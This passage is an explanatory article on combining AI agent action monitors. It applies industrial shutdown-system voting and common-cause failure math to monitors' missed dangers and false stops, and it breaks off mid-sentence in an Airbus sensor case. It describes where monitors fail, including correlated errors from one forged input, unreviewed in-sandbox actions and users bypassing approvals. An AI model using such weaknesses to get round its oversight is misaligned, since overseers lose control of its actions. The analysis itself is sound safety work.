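# Redundant monitors for AI agents' actions: balancing false stops against missed dangers

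## What an action monitor does, and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages or move money. An action monitor judges a proposed action before the tool carries it out and returns one of two verdicts, allow or stop. The monitor can be a second language model, a program of fixed rules or a person. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) uses the word for anything that returns a verdict on a proposed action. Since August 2026, new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have run under a monitor by default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

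Chemical plants have had the same problem for decades. An emergency shutdown system must close the valves when the pressure is too high and leave them open the rest of the time. Engineers install several sensors, combine their outputs by voting, and calculate how often the result will be wrong. The same calculation can be applied to agents fairly easily, but its assumptions may not hold for them.

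### One action, from proposal to verdict

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's internal log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work in a code repository. They can be local, on the user's machine, or remote, on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them.

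The product's documentation, Anthropic's *Permission modes*, describes how Claude Code checks that command when a monitor is in place. Claude Code first compares the command with the user's rules, and a matching allow or deny rule usually decides whether it runs. If no rule matches, most read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory run without review, so the agent's listing of the branches would ordinarily go through. The delete changes something on a server, so it goes to the monitor, a separate model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands but withholds the agent's explanations and tool output, since either could contain text that sways the verdict.

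If the classifier allows the command, the command runs. If the classifier stops it, the agent gets the reason and can try something else, such as asking which branches the user meant. Anthropic expects a stop in this case because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only local branches. After three stops in a row, or twenty in a session, an interactive session goes back to asking the user for approval. If the classifier returns no readable verdict, Claude Code blocks the action. A fault in the monitor therefore tends to delay work rather than let a dangerous action through, much as a plant engineer wires a shutdown circuit so that a broken connection shuts down the plant.

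### Two errors with different denominators

A monitor makes a *false stop* when it stops a harmless action and a *miss* when it allows a dangerous one. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) calls these errors false alarms and missed detections, and matches them to type I and type II errors in statistics. Anthropic reports them as false-positive and false-negative rates.

Let $f$ be the probability that a monitor stops an action, given that the action is harmless, and $m$ the probability that it allows an action, given that the action is dangerous. Overall accuracy is close to useless as a measure when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a monitor that allows everything is right 99.9% of the time but has $m = 1$.

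Both definitions also rely on the assumption that every action is in fact either dangerous or harmless. This is easy to determine for a pressure limit. Whether a deletion is dangerous depends on what the user authorised, and the same command is harmless if the user named those branches. Zanolini separates factual checks, which have one right answer, from judgements, on which correct monitors may legitimately disagree. Many of a coding agent's actions seem to require judgements, so any measured $m$ or $f$ depends partly on who labelled the test cases.

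Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a monitor that reviews actions that must leave its sandbox, the walled-off area where the agent may work freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the monitor's traffic with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and run unreviewed. The monitor reviews the other 720, allows 713 and stops 7. After four of the stops, the agent continues by a safer route, and after the other three it asks the user. Even if all seven stops were mistaken, false stops would make up only about 1% of the reviewed actions. But the counts don't show how many of the stops were justified, or whether any of the 713 allowed actions were dangerous.

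A false stop can itself be dangerous, although IEC 61508, the standard that governs electronic safety systems, classes its plant equivalent as a safe failure. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give the example of an airbag that inflates on the motorway. Repeated interruptions can also lead to missed dangers. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that frequent false trips wear down operators' trust until they bypass the safeguard, temporarily or for good. Trębacz and colleagues describe something similar among Codex users, some of whom avoid constant approval requests by switching to a mode with no enforced limits, or by writing rules that automatically approve whole classes of commands.

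Safety terms from industrial plants apply fairly well to monitors. *Concepts and Requirements*, a set of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, defines a *demand* as an event or condition that requires the safety function to act. For a monitor, every dangerous action the agent proposes is a demand, and the *base rate* is the share of checked actions that are dangerous.

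| In a plant | For an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Sensor | Monitor |
| Logic solver, which counts the sensors' signals | Code that counts the verdicts and runs or blocks the action |
| Demand: an upset that calls for shutdown | A dangerous action that the agent proposes |
| Trip | Stop |
| Spurious trip | False stop |
| Failure on demand, with its probability, the PFD | Miss, with its probability $m$ |
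| Safe state: a state in which the accident cannot happen | The action has not run |
| Proof test: a planned search for hidden faults | A planted dangerous action, to see whether the monitor stops it |

The comparison with plant safety systems is weakest on how often each system is needed. Under plant standards, operation is low-demand when demands come no more than once a year. A sensor can have a hidden fault for months between demands, so plant engineers work with failure rates over time. An action monitor returns a verdict on each action it checks, so the natural unit is a probability of error per action.

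### Voting, and what M counts

One remedy for either error is to add monitors and combine their verdicts. The notation MooN, read "M out of N", means that the system stops an action when at least M of its N monitors vote to stop it. Under 1oo2, either of two monitors can stop the action. Under 2oo2, both must vote to stop it, and under 2oo3, any two of three must. A *cascade*, in which a second monitor sees only what the first has flagged, stops an action only when both vote to stop it, so it counts as 2oo2.

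Here, M always counts votes to *stop* an action, whereas work on AI monitors often counts approvals, as Zanolini's rules do. A rule that requires K approvals out of N stops the action once N − K + 1 monitors vote against it. Requiring all N monitors to approve is therefore 1ooN, the most cautious arrangement, although it sounds like NooN. Requiring two approvals out of three happens to be 2oo3 under either convention, which hides the difference, but requiring three out of four is 2oo4.

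Suppose the monitors all have the same $m$ and $f$ and err independently, meaning that one monitor's error on an action makes another's neither more nor less likely. Under 1oo2, a dangerous action gets through only if both monitors miss it, which has probability $m \times m = m^2$. Analog Devices' *Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture* quotes the same condition from IEC 61508, that both channels must fail dangerously before the safety function fails. A harmless action runs only if neither monitor stops it, which has probability $(1-f)^2$, so the probability of a false stop is $1-(1-f)^2 = 2f - f^2$. For small $f$ this is nearly $2f$, which matches the rule in *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), by the engineering consultancy Kenexis, that 1oo2 doubles the rate of spurious trips.

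The two calculations are swapped for 2oo2, because a dangerous action gets through if either monitor misses it, while a harmless one is stopped only if both monitors flag it. Under 2oo3, a dangerous action gets through when exactly two monitors miss it (which can happen in three ways) or when all three do, so the probability of a miss is $3m^2(1-m) + m^3 = 3m^2 - 2m^3$. The formula for false stops is the same, with $f$ in place of $m$. The percentages below are for a hypothetical monitor that misses 10% of dangerous actions and stops 1% of harmless ones.

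| Arrangement | Miss | False stop | Miss at $m$ = 10% | False stop at $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | $m$ | $f$ | 10% | 1% |
| 1oo2 | $m^2$ | $2f - f^2$ | 1% | 1.99% |
| 2oo2 | $2m - m^2$ | $f^2$ | 19% | 0.01% |
| 2oo3 | $3m^2 - 2m^3$ | $3f^2 - 2f^3$ | 2.8% | 0.03% |

With two monitors, reducing one kind of error increases the other. With three, stopping an action when at least two monitors flag it (2oo3) produces fewer misses and fewer false stops than a single monitor, as long as the miss rate $m$ and the false-stop rate $f$ are each below one half. The formulas don't account for failures in the code that counts the votes. Analog Devices notes that in hardware, a voter that can fail on its own defeats the redundancy behind it.

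### The mirror rule

The miss formula for 1oo2 is the false-stop formula for 2oo2 with the miss probability in place of the false-stop probability. Likewise, the miss formula for 2oo2 matches the false-stop formula for 1oo2. In general, the miss formula for MooN matches the false-stop formula for (N − M + 1)ooN.

Ye explains it with two valves in series on a pipeline. To stop the flow in an emergency, one closing valve is enough, so the pair works as 1oo2. To keep the flow going on an ordinary day, both valves must stay open, and for that purpose the same pair is 2oo2. Five sensors voting 2oo5 work the same way. Two sensors can trip the plant, so avoiding a spurious trip takes at least four that do not read falsely, and 5 − 2 + 1 is 4. In symbols, a miss needs N − M + 1 monitors to err and a false stop needs M:

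$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_{k=N-M+1}^{N} \binom{N}{k} m^k (1-m)^{N-k}, \qquad P(\text{false stop}) = \sum_{k=M}^{N} \binom{N}{k} f^k (1-f)^{N-k}$$

According to Lundteigen and Rausand, a MooN arrangement can tolerate N − M monitors that fail to act and M − 1 that act without cause. These add up to N − 1 whatever the value of M, so each extra monitor adds one tolerable error, and the choice of M determines only which kind. A 2oo3 arrangement tolerates one error of each kind, while 2oo4 tolerates two missing votes and one false one.

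### Why most stops are false when danger is rare

Take the single monitor from the table and give it 100,000 actions, of which 0.1% are dangerous. That makes 100 dangerous actions and 99,900 harmless ones. The monitor stops 90 of the 100. It also stops 1% of the 99,900, which is 999. Of its 1,089 stops, only 90 are right, or 8.3%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through these same figures for a hypothetical defence against deception attacks. With $b$ for the base rate, the share of stops that are right, or precision, is

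$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}$$

Even a monitor that caught all 100 dangerous actions would be right in only 9.1% of its stops, so better detection barely helps. Cutting $f$ from 1% to 0.1% without improving detection raises that share to 47.4%, and true stops outnumber false ones only once $f$ falls below about 0.09%. The computer scientist Axelsson reached the same conclusion about alarms for computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In Axelsson's example, two break-ins a day account for 20 of a million log records. Even a detector that catches all 20 must keep its false-alarm rate to about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine.

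Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides a rough check on whether 0.1% is a fair guess for agents. It sampled nearly a million tool calls and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, a category that includes sending an email to a customer. Most such emails do no harm, so 0.8% looks more like an upper bound on the share of harmful calls than an estimate of it. Even that bound is rough, because a Claude model classified the calls.

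Test results can hide all this because test sets contain so many dangerous cases. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a detector of failed agent runs had a precision of 0.97 to 0.99, but 87% of the runs in the test were failures. According to the paper, most flags are false alarms at realistic failure rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) adjusted for the attack rate when evaluating a detector that ranked attacked runs above clean ones fairly well. With attacks in 2% of runs, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for each true one.

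A strict monitor can be worth keeping even when its precision is low. Over the same 100,000 actions, 1oo2 stops 99 dangerous actions and 1,988 harmless ones. Compared with the single monitor, it has 9 fewer misses and 989 more false stops, which is worthwhile if a miss does more harm than about 110 false stops. That is plainly the case when a false stop means one retry for the agent and a miss means losing a production database.

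Designers can also raise the base rate by choosing which actions the monitor checks. Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 Codex actions were dangerous and that all 10 had to leave the sandbox. Reviewing everything with the invented monitor would give 9 true stops and about 100 false ones. Reviewing only the 720 actions that had to leave the sandbox would give the same 9 true stops and about 7 false ones, because the base rate among checked actions would rise from 0.1% to 1.4%. However, the monitor would never check a dangerous action inside the sandbox, a gap that Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge.

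### Independence is an assumption

In theory, 2oo3 stops 97 of the 100 dangerous actions among the 100,000 and makes only 30 false stops. Both figures rest on the strong assumption that the monitors err independently.

The table's figures depend heavily on the assumption that monitors err independently. The chance that two monitors both miss a dangerous action is $m \times c$, where $m$ is the chance that the first misses it and $c$ is the chance that the second misses it *given that the first has*. Independence makes $c$ equal to $m$, here 10%, so 1oo2 misses 1% of dangerous actions. If $c$ is really 50%, it misses 5%. The effect on false stops is larger. If the second monitor repeats half of the first one's false stops, 2oo2 makes 500 false stops in the 100,000 actions, not the 10 shown in the table. Voting reduces rare errors by a larger factor when they are independent, so shared errors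 undo more of the benefit. If the monitors always err together, every row of the table has the same rates as a single monitor, with 10% of dangerous actions missed and 1% of safe actions stopped. Zanolini gives the example of three strong models that all read the same forged invoice, which amount to one monitor counted three times.

Plant engineers call this common-cause failure and represent it in their formulas with a term called the beta factor. The value of $c$ has to come from records of how real sensors, programs, models and people have failed, because no formula supplies it. The cases that follow are evidence of how far $c$ is from $m$.

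## A plant shutdown system: how voting sets the rate of missed and false trips

In Ye's example, a stretch of pipeline built for 139 bar feeds a stretch built for only 48. A control valve normally keeps the pressure down, but if the pressure still reaches 48 bar, an emergency shutdown has to cut the flow. Three transmitters measure the pressure, and a logic unit triggers the shutdown if at least two of them signal for it (2oo3 voting). The logic unit then signals two shutdown valves, placed one behind the other in the pipe, to close. Either valve can stop the flow on its own, so they work as a 1oo2 pair.

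The shutdown works only if the transmitters, the logic unit and the valves all work, so its PFD is close to the sum of the three stages' PFDs. Its spurious trip rate is the sum of their spurious trip rates. We start with the transmitters because several devices measuring the same pressure are the plant's closest parallel to several monitors judging the same action.

### Hidden and revealed failures

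Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (safety instrumented systems) uses a pressure switch to explain the two ways to fail. The plant may run only while current flows through the switch's circuit. If the wiring breaks, the current stops and the plant shuts down for no reason, which is a false trip that everyone on site notices at once. If the contacts weld together, the switch can no longer cut the current, and the fault stays hidden until a technician tests the switch or the pressure rises.

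A self-test inside the device finds some dangerous faults and raises an alarm in the control room. Technicians are supposed to repair these within days. The faults that no self-test catches matter most for the PFD, because they can last the whole time between two proof tests, typically a year.

### From a failure rate to an average PFD

Let $\lambda$ be the rate at which a device develops hidden faults and $\tau$ the time between proof tests. Vatn (2022), in *TPK4120*, a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives the PFD of a single device from these two numbers. Just after a test, the device works. The probability that it has failed by a time $t$ later is $1-e^{-\lambda t}$, which is close to $\lambda t$ as long as $\lambda t$ is small. The PFD therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to $\lambda\tau$. Then the next test finds any fault,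 a technician repairs it, and the climb starts again. A demand can come at any point on the way up, so the useful figure is the average height of the line:

$$\text{PFD} = \frac{1}{\tau}\int_0^{\tau} \lambda t \, dt = \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

Put another way, a hidden fault begins on average halfway between two tests, so it lasts for half the interval.

Kenexis uses a device with a PFD of 0.033. If technicians test it once a year, $\lambda\tau$ is 0.066 and the device develops a hidden fault about once in 15 years. (The exact exponential gives an average of 0.0323, so the linear approximation overstates the PFD by about 2%.) Testing the same device twice a year would halve the PFD if the tests found every hidden fault and caused none, but real tests can miss faults or cause new ones.

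There is no obvious reason for an AI monitor's miss probability $m$ to rise between tests unless something changes, such as the model behind it. But individual errors combine in the same way as in a plant shutdown system.

### Four arrangements without shared failures

Under 1oo2, the pair misses a demand only if both devices have a hidden fault. At time $t$ after a test that probability is $(\lambda t)^2$, and its average over the interval is $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$. With $\lambda\tau$ at 0.066, the average is 0.0015. Squaring one device's average of 0.033, as in the rule for independent monitors, would give 0.0011. The true figure is a third higher because technicians test both devices on the same day, so both are most likely to have a hidden fault at the same time, just before the next test. Vatn points out that this makes the devices statistically dependent although nothing physical connects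 them. Testing one device halfway between the tests of the other cuts the pair's PFD by 38%.

Under 2oo2, a hidden fault in either device is enough to cause a miss, so the PFD is twice $\lambda\tau/2$, or $\lambda\tau$. Under 2oo3, a miss requires hidden faults in any two devices. There are three such pairs, each with an average probability of $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$, so the PFD is $(\lambda\tau)^2$.

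For false trips, let $s$ be the rate at which one device signals danger without cause and $r$ the time it takes to repair the device. As before, 1oo2 doubles the rate, to $2s$. Under 2oo2, one device must give a false signal (rate $2s$) and the other must do the same before the first is repaired (probability $sr$), so the rate is $2s^2r$. Under 2oo3, any of the three devices can give the first false signal (rate $3s$) and either of the other two can give the second (probability $2sr$), so the rate is $6s^2r$. Kenexis takes $s$ to be 4.5 per million hours, and its results correspond to a repair time of about 72 hours.

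| Arrangement | PFD | PFD, value | Spurious trip rate | False trips per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | $\lambda\tau/2$ | 0.033 | $s$ | 4.5 |
| 1oo2 | $(\lambda\tau)^2/3$ | 0.0015 | $2s$ | 9.0 |
| 2oo2 | $\lambda\tau$ | 0.066 | $2s^2r$ | 0.0029 |
| 2oo3 | $(\lambda\tau)^2$ | 0.0044 | $6s^2r$ | 0.0087 |

Compared with a single device, 2oo3 has about an eighth of the misses and one five-hundredth of the false trips. False trips fall much further because a false signal is noticeable. It causes a trip only if a second device also gives a false signal within three days, whereas a hidden fault can remain for months until a second device fails too. Taken literally, the last row means one false trip in 13,000 years, which is not a credible rate.

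### What a beta factor of 15% does

The number is so small because the formulas allow two devices to fail together only by coincidence. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the usual remedy to K. N. Fleming, who introduced the beta-factor model in 1975. It splits each device's failure rate in two:

$$\lambda = (1-\beta)\lambda + \beta\lambda$$

The first part covers the device's independent failures, and the second covers failures from a shared cause that disables all the redundant devices at once. Voting can't protect against shared failures, so they act like one extra device in series with the whole group, with a PFD of $\beta\lambda\tau/2$. The false trip rate has a similar term, $\beta s$.

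The next table uses Ye's formulas for false trips and a beta of 15% for both kinds of error.

| Arrangement | PFD | PFD, value | Spurious trip rate | False trips per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | $\lambda\tau/2$ | 0.033 | $s$ | 4.5 |
| 1oo2 | $[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2/3 + \beta\lambda\tau/2$ | 0.0060 | $2s$ | 9.0 |
| 2oo2 | $\lambda\tau$ | 0.066 | $2(1-\beta)^2s^2r + \beta s$ | 0.68 |
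| 2oo3 | $[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2 + \beta\lambda\tau/2$ | 0.0081 | $6(1-\beta)^2s^2r + \beta s$ | 0.68 |

(Ye leaves out the shared term wherever a single fault already decides the outcome. A strict count would put 2oo2 at 0.061 and 1oo2 at 8.3 false trips, because two devices that fail together cause one event and not two.)

The shared term in the PFD is $0.15 \times 0.033$, or 0.00495, which is 83% of the total for 1oo2 and 61% for 2oo3. Failures that hit every device at once cause about 99% of false trips under 2oo2 and 2oo3, so the two arrangements now have practically equal false trip rates, where they differed threefold before shared failures were included. A 2oo3 group now has about seven times fewer false trips than a single transmitter, rather than five hundred times fewer.

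A third device hardly reduces misses either. Three transmitters voting 1oo3 would have a PFD of 0.0050 in this model, compared with 0.0060 for two. Getting below that floor requires reducing $\beta$, making each device fail less often, or testing more frequently.

These figures also give the quantity that matters for AI monitors, the chance $c$ that a second monitor misses a danger that the first has missed. For the 1oo2 pair, $c$ is 0.0060 divided by 0.033, or 18%. Without shared failures it would be 4.4%. Even a seemingly modest beta factor therefore makes the second transmitter about four times as likely to be dead when the first one is.

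### The logic unit and the valves

*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* has figures for a complete chain of the same kind, with three transmitters voting 2oo3, a redundant logic unit and two valves voting 1oo2.

These training slides from 2024 assume yearly tests and a beta of 10% for the transmitters and the valves. The transmitters contribute 0.000236 to the risk, the logic unit 0.0000019 and the valves 0.00105, for a total of 0.00129. The valves account for 81% of the total and the transmitters for 18%, so perfect transmitters would still leave more than four fifths of the risk.

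Shared failures also dominate within the stages. The transmitters have a hidden-failure rate of 0.5 per million hours, so their shared term is about 0.00022, or 93% of their PFD. This percentage rises as individual devices become more reliable, because the independent term shrinks with the square of the failure rate, while the shared term shrinks only in proportion to it.

### Why the Norwegian method corrects the beta factor

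In the formulas above, the shared term is the same for 1oo2 and 2oo3. Rausand and Lundteigen trace this to the assumption that a shared cause always disables every device. In practice, a shared cause often disables only some of them. Blocked tubing might disable just two of three transmitters, which is enough for a miss under 2oo3.

PDS, a calculation method developed at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, allows for such partial failures. It redefines $\beta$ as the probability that, if a particular device has failed, a second has also failed from a shared cause. If two have failed, $\beta_2$ is the probability that a third has too. The 2013 version of the method sets $\beta_2$ at 0.5, based on expert judgement.

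Let $Q$ be the probability that one given device has a hidden fault. All three have failed together with probability $\beta_2\beta Q$. One particular pair has failed, with the third device still working, with probability $(1-\beta_2)\beta Q$, and three devices contain three such pairs. A 2oo3 group misses the demand in every one of these cases:

$$3(1-\beta_2)\beta Q + \beta_2\beta Q = (3-2\beta_2)\beta Q = 2\beta Q$$

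With $Q$ = 0.033 and $\beta$ = 15%, each of the three pairs contributes about 0.0025, and so does the triple failure. The total is 0.0099, twice the shared term of the standard model. If $\beta_2$ were 1, so that two failures always brought a third, the factor would be 1 instead of 2 and the result would match the standard model.

The PDS formula also keeps the independent term at its full 0.0044, a small simplification on the cautious side. The PFD of the 2oo3 group then rises from 0.0081 under the standard model to 0.0143, which is only 2.3 times better than one transmitter. The PFD of the 1oo2 pair barely changes, from 0.0060 to 0.0064, because a shared failure in a pair always disables both devices. For 1oo3, which misses only if all three fail, the factor is 0.5, and the PFD falls from 0.0050 to about 0.0025.

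It also applies to false trips. Two false signals trip a 2oo3 group, so the factor is again 2, and the false trip rate rises from 0.68 to about 1.35 per million hours.

The difference can decide whether a design is acceptable. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. Vatn gives the PFD range as 0.01 to 0.1 for level 1 and 0.001 to 0.01 for level 2. If the transmitters were the whole function, the standard model would put them in level 2, while the PDS method would put them in level 1.

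### What 12,000 maintenance records showed

All of this depends on $\beta$. For a long time the petroleum industry had little evidence for the values it used, and they came mostly from expert judgement and nuclear plants. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) looked for field data in about 12,000 maintenance notifications, the entries that staff make when equipment needs attention. The notifications came from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities and covered three to four years.

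At each facility, the SINTEF researchers spent three to five days with the people responsible for automation, processes and mechanical equipment. Together they classified the fault in each notification as safe, dangerous but detected, or dangerous and hidden. They counted hidden faults as a shared failure if the faults were in the same type of equipment, had the same root cause, and came to light in the same test or at about the same time. They recorded a lone fault that could have spread, such as one valve that a technician had adjusted wrongly, as a potential shared failure and left it out of the estimates.

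Staff had not identified many of the shared failures as shared, even when the same fault had appeared in test after test. The reviews also found that several detected faults had waited weeks for repair, whereas calculations tend to ignore such faults on the assumption that they will be repaired promptly.

Turning the counts into a beta factor takes some judgement. The level transmitters, for example, had 54 hidden faults, 13 of which came from three shared failures that hit nine, two and two devices. The plain proportion is 13 out of 54, or 24%, but one event accounts for nine of the 13 faults. Counting each shared failure as if it had hit just two devices gives 13%. An estimator that matches the PDS definition gives 18%. It requires the number of devices exposed each time, which the records don't contain, so the researchers assumed nine, the size of the largest event. They gave this estimator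 the most weight and chose 15% for process transmitters of every kind.

| Equipment | Hidden faults | Of which in shared failures | Old beta (2013) | New beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 7% | 15% |
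| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 6% | 15% |

Every beta value more than doubled. For the 2oo3 transmitters above, the PDS method gives a PFD of 0.0083 with the old beta of 6% and 0.0143 with the new one, so the same hardware drops from level 2 to level 1. Because the new values rely on the PDS definition of $\beta$, they fit the corrected formula better than the standard one. Putting 15% into the standard formula for 2oo3 therefore probably gives too low a PFD.

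Results varied widely around the averages. For shutdown valves, the group with the most data, estimates for individual facilities ran from 5% to 40%. On one facility, every hidden fire-damper fault was part of a shared failure, while some equipment groups elsewhere had no shared failures. Hauge and colleagues counted devices that failed together even if they served different safety functions, which may overstate how often a vote is defeated. But Lundteigen, a co-author of the study, mentions in a Norwegian slide presentation, *Erfaring med fellesfeil etter driftsgjennomganger*, that doubtful cases were not counted as shared, which could understate it.

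A later handbook, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021), updated SINTEF's beta values in light of the field study. It gives 8% for shutdown valves above the waterline, between the old 5% and the proposed 12%. It also gives a hidden-failure rate of 2.3 per million hours for such a valve, which means a PFD of 0.010 with yearly tests. By the standard formula, a 1oo2 pair of these valves has a PFD of 0.0009 at a beta of 8% and 0.0013 at 12%. At 5% and 40%, the lowest and highest betas among the facilities, the PFD would be 0.0006 and 0.0041, a much wider range.

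### Root causes, coupling factors and defences

A shared failure needs both a root cause, which is the basic reason a device fails, and a coupling factor, which is the property that exposes several devices to that cause. In an example from Hauge and colleagues, a calibration error becomes a shared failure when the same technician calibrates all the similar transmitters on a vessel in the same way.

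Two transmitters on one pipe are always coupled to some degree, since they usually have the same make, weather and calibration procedure. Lundteigen warns against concluding that all their faults are shared. A fault is shared only if one explanation accounts for it in each device.

The events in the field study are mostly mundane:

- Nine level transmitters gave wrong readings because their measuring principle did not suit the vessels.
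- Five pressure transmitters were off because of unclear measuring principles and faulty calibration, and three more had a measuring range set the opposite way round from what the engineers intended.
- Three pressure transmitters near one another had clogged tubing.
- Eleven shutdown valves were of a type that opens when it loses power, in places that called for one that closes.
- On one facility, all the shutdown valves on the risers, the pipes that connect a platform to the seabed, closed properly at normal pressure but not at low pressure, when the shutdown would need them.

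In most of these cases, people chose, installed or adjusted several devices on the same mistaken basis; hardly any involved parts wearing out at the same time. That makes the data more relevant to AI monitors than the hardware might suggest, because copies of a model also share their design and, often, their instructions. The riser valves show a different problem. Whether they worked depended on the conditions at the moment of the demand, which the beta-factor model does not account for.

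Sand filters, better training and watertight junction boxes remove root causes of shared failures and, as Rausand and Lundteigen note, reduce independent failures too. Engineers can also weaken the coupling between devices by mounting transmitters on different sections of pipe, shielding them from sea spray, or using devices that work on different principles.

Diversity, the last of these, also leads to more mistakes, because technicians who look after many kinds of device know each one less well. Hauge and colleagues think diversity can still be worthwhile for level measurement, where changing fluids can cause any one measuring principle to fail. They expect less benefit for valves and pressure transmitters, which behave more predictably.

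Repairs that treat only the symptom leave the shared cause in place. At some facilities, technicians ran slow valves several times until they closed fast enough, then put them back into service. Six fire dampers on one air inlet failed a test together, nobody investigated the cause further, and the same six failed together again two years later.

A shared cause is also easy to confuse with a shared component. During a fire at one facility, several shutdown valves closed too slowly. One hydraulic unit powered them all, and it had just come back from an overhaul, probably with air left in the lines. The researchers argue that the calculation should treat such a unit as a separate component. Including it in $\beta$ would hide the one item that someone could fix. Two pressure sensors that share one plugged connection are a similar case, as are Zanolini's three models that all read one forged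 invoice.

Designers who have no field data can estimate $\beta$ from a checklist in IEC 61508, which gives points for measures such as separation, diversity and training. For sensors and valves, the resulting values are between 1% and 10%, so even the highest is below the 15% that the field study proposes for transmitters. Hauge and colleagues observe that separating redundant devices better may not change the estimate, because reaching the next value in the table usually takes several improvements.

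Lundteigen argues that redundancy is still useful, because a pair of valves removes most of the failures of a single one, roughly a share of $1-\beta$. Lundteigen is more worried about coupling between barriers that analysts treat as separate. For example, two safety functions may use the same model of valve, and risk analyses often leave that connection out.

### How false trips turn into misses

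The 1oo2 transmitters' rate of one false trip every 13 years adds up across a facility, which often has several hundred safety functions. With 300 of them, 1oo2 transmitters alone would cause about 24 false shutdowns a year, and 2oo3 transmitters about two by the standard model, or between three and four with the PDS correction.

Each shutdown loses production and also creates danger. People have to find out what happened and restart the process, and Ye points out that every intervention is another opportunity for human error. Lundteigen and Rausand add that start-up is hazardous and that stopping and starting puts extra stress on equipment. If the outlet valve of a separator (a vessel that splits oil from gas and water) closes without cause, it may even set off the kind of event that the safety system is meant to prevent.

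Operators who have had enough of this may bypass the system, and the formulas make it possible to estimate the damage. While a bypass is in place, the PFD is 1. If operators bypass the 1oo2 transmitters for a fraction $p$ of the time, their average PFD becomes

$$p + (1-p)\times 0.0060$$

Bypassing the group for a little over two days a year is enough to double its PFD. In the standard model, the PFD of 1oo2 is only 0.0021 lower than that of 2oo3, which is equivalent to about 18 hours a year. If extra false trips lead operators to bypass a 1oo2 group for 18 hours a year more than they would a 2oo3 group, 1oo2 loses its advantage. With the PDS figures, the margin is about three days. These break-even points are low, but there seem to be no good data on how bypass time grows with the false-trip rate, so it is unclear whether plants reach them.

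This helps to explain why Clause 10.3.2 of IEC 61511, the standard for safety systems in the process industry, requires designers to state the maximum allowable spurious trip rate for each safety function. If the PFD were the only target, a designer could meet it by adding devices and letting any one of them trip the plant, which would cause more false trips. Ye finds that engineers often overlook the requirement. The standards give no formula for the rate, and some formulas in circulation are wrong. One for 2oo4, in a technical report from the American automation society ISA, does not account for the fact that 2oo4 becomes 3oo4 when the aim is to avoid false trips.

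### A separate beta for false trips

For convenience, the second table above used 15% for both kinds of error. Lundteigen and Rausand use separate beta factors for misses and false trips because the shared causes may differ. A stuck actuator, the part that moves a valve, can keep the valve from closing on command, but it cannot make the valve close without a command. If the shared cause is sticky actuators, the beta for misses may be high while the beta for false trips is low. Lundteigen and Rausand caution that the IEC checklist, which covers dangerous failures, may not suit false trips.

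Hauge and colleagues' field study estimated $\beta$ from hidden dangerous faults only, so their 15% does not directly measure the $\beta$ for false trips. That value remains uncertain, and under 2oo3 the false-trip rate is almost exactly proportional to it. The transmitters would have 0.23 false trips per million hours at 5% and 1.35 at 30%. Likewise, measuring how often two AI monitors miss the same dangerous action does not establish how often they stop the same harmless one.

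Many false trips involve no fault. Lundteigen and Rausand describe flame detectors that react to the sun's reflection, or to a real flame from a welder's torch. They count these "false demands" in a separate term, which voting does not reduce. Working detectors that face the same way may all pick up the same light. An AI monitor's false stops are probably closer to false demands than to equipment faults, because the monitor works as intended but classifies a harmless action as dangerous. Whether a second monitor corrects the mistake depends on whether it also misclassifies the action.

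## Two airliners with frozen sensors: a vote that discarded the correct reading

On two Airbus flights, in 2008 and 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors froze at almost the same angle. Because the frozen pair agreed, the flight-control computers kept using them and discarded the correct reading from the third. Near Perpignan in 2008, a protection against stalling failed to act, and all seven people on board died. In 2014, on a flight from Bilbao, the same protection forced the nose down when the aeroplane was in no danger of stalling.

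### How the computers compare three sensors

The angle of attack is the angle at which the oncoming air meets the aeroplane. If it gets too large, the wings stall and lose much of their lift. A320-family aeroplanes measure it with three small vanes on the fuselage that turn with the airflow, each connected to its own air data unit. The *Interim Report* (2015) of the BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau, explains what the flight-control computers do with the three readings.

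The computers average all three readings and reject any unit whose reading differs from that mean by more than a set threshold. As long as they have not rejected unit 1 or 2, they use only those two for further calculations, so sensor 3 affects the mean but not the angle on which the computers act.

Suppose sensors 1 and 2 both read $x$ and sensor 3 reads $y$. The mean is $(2x+y)/3$, so the distances from it are

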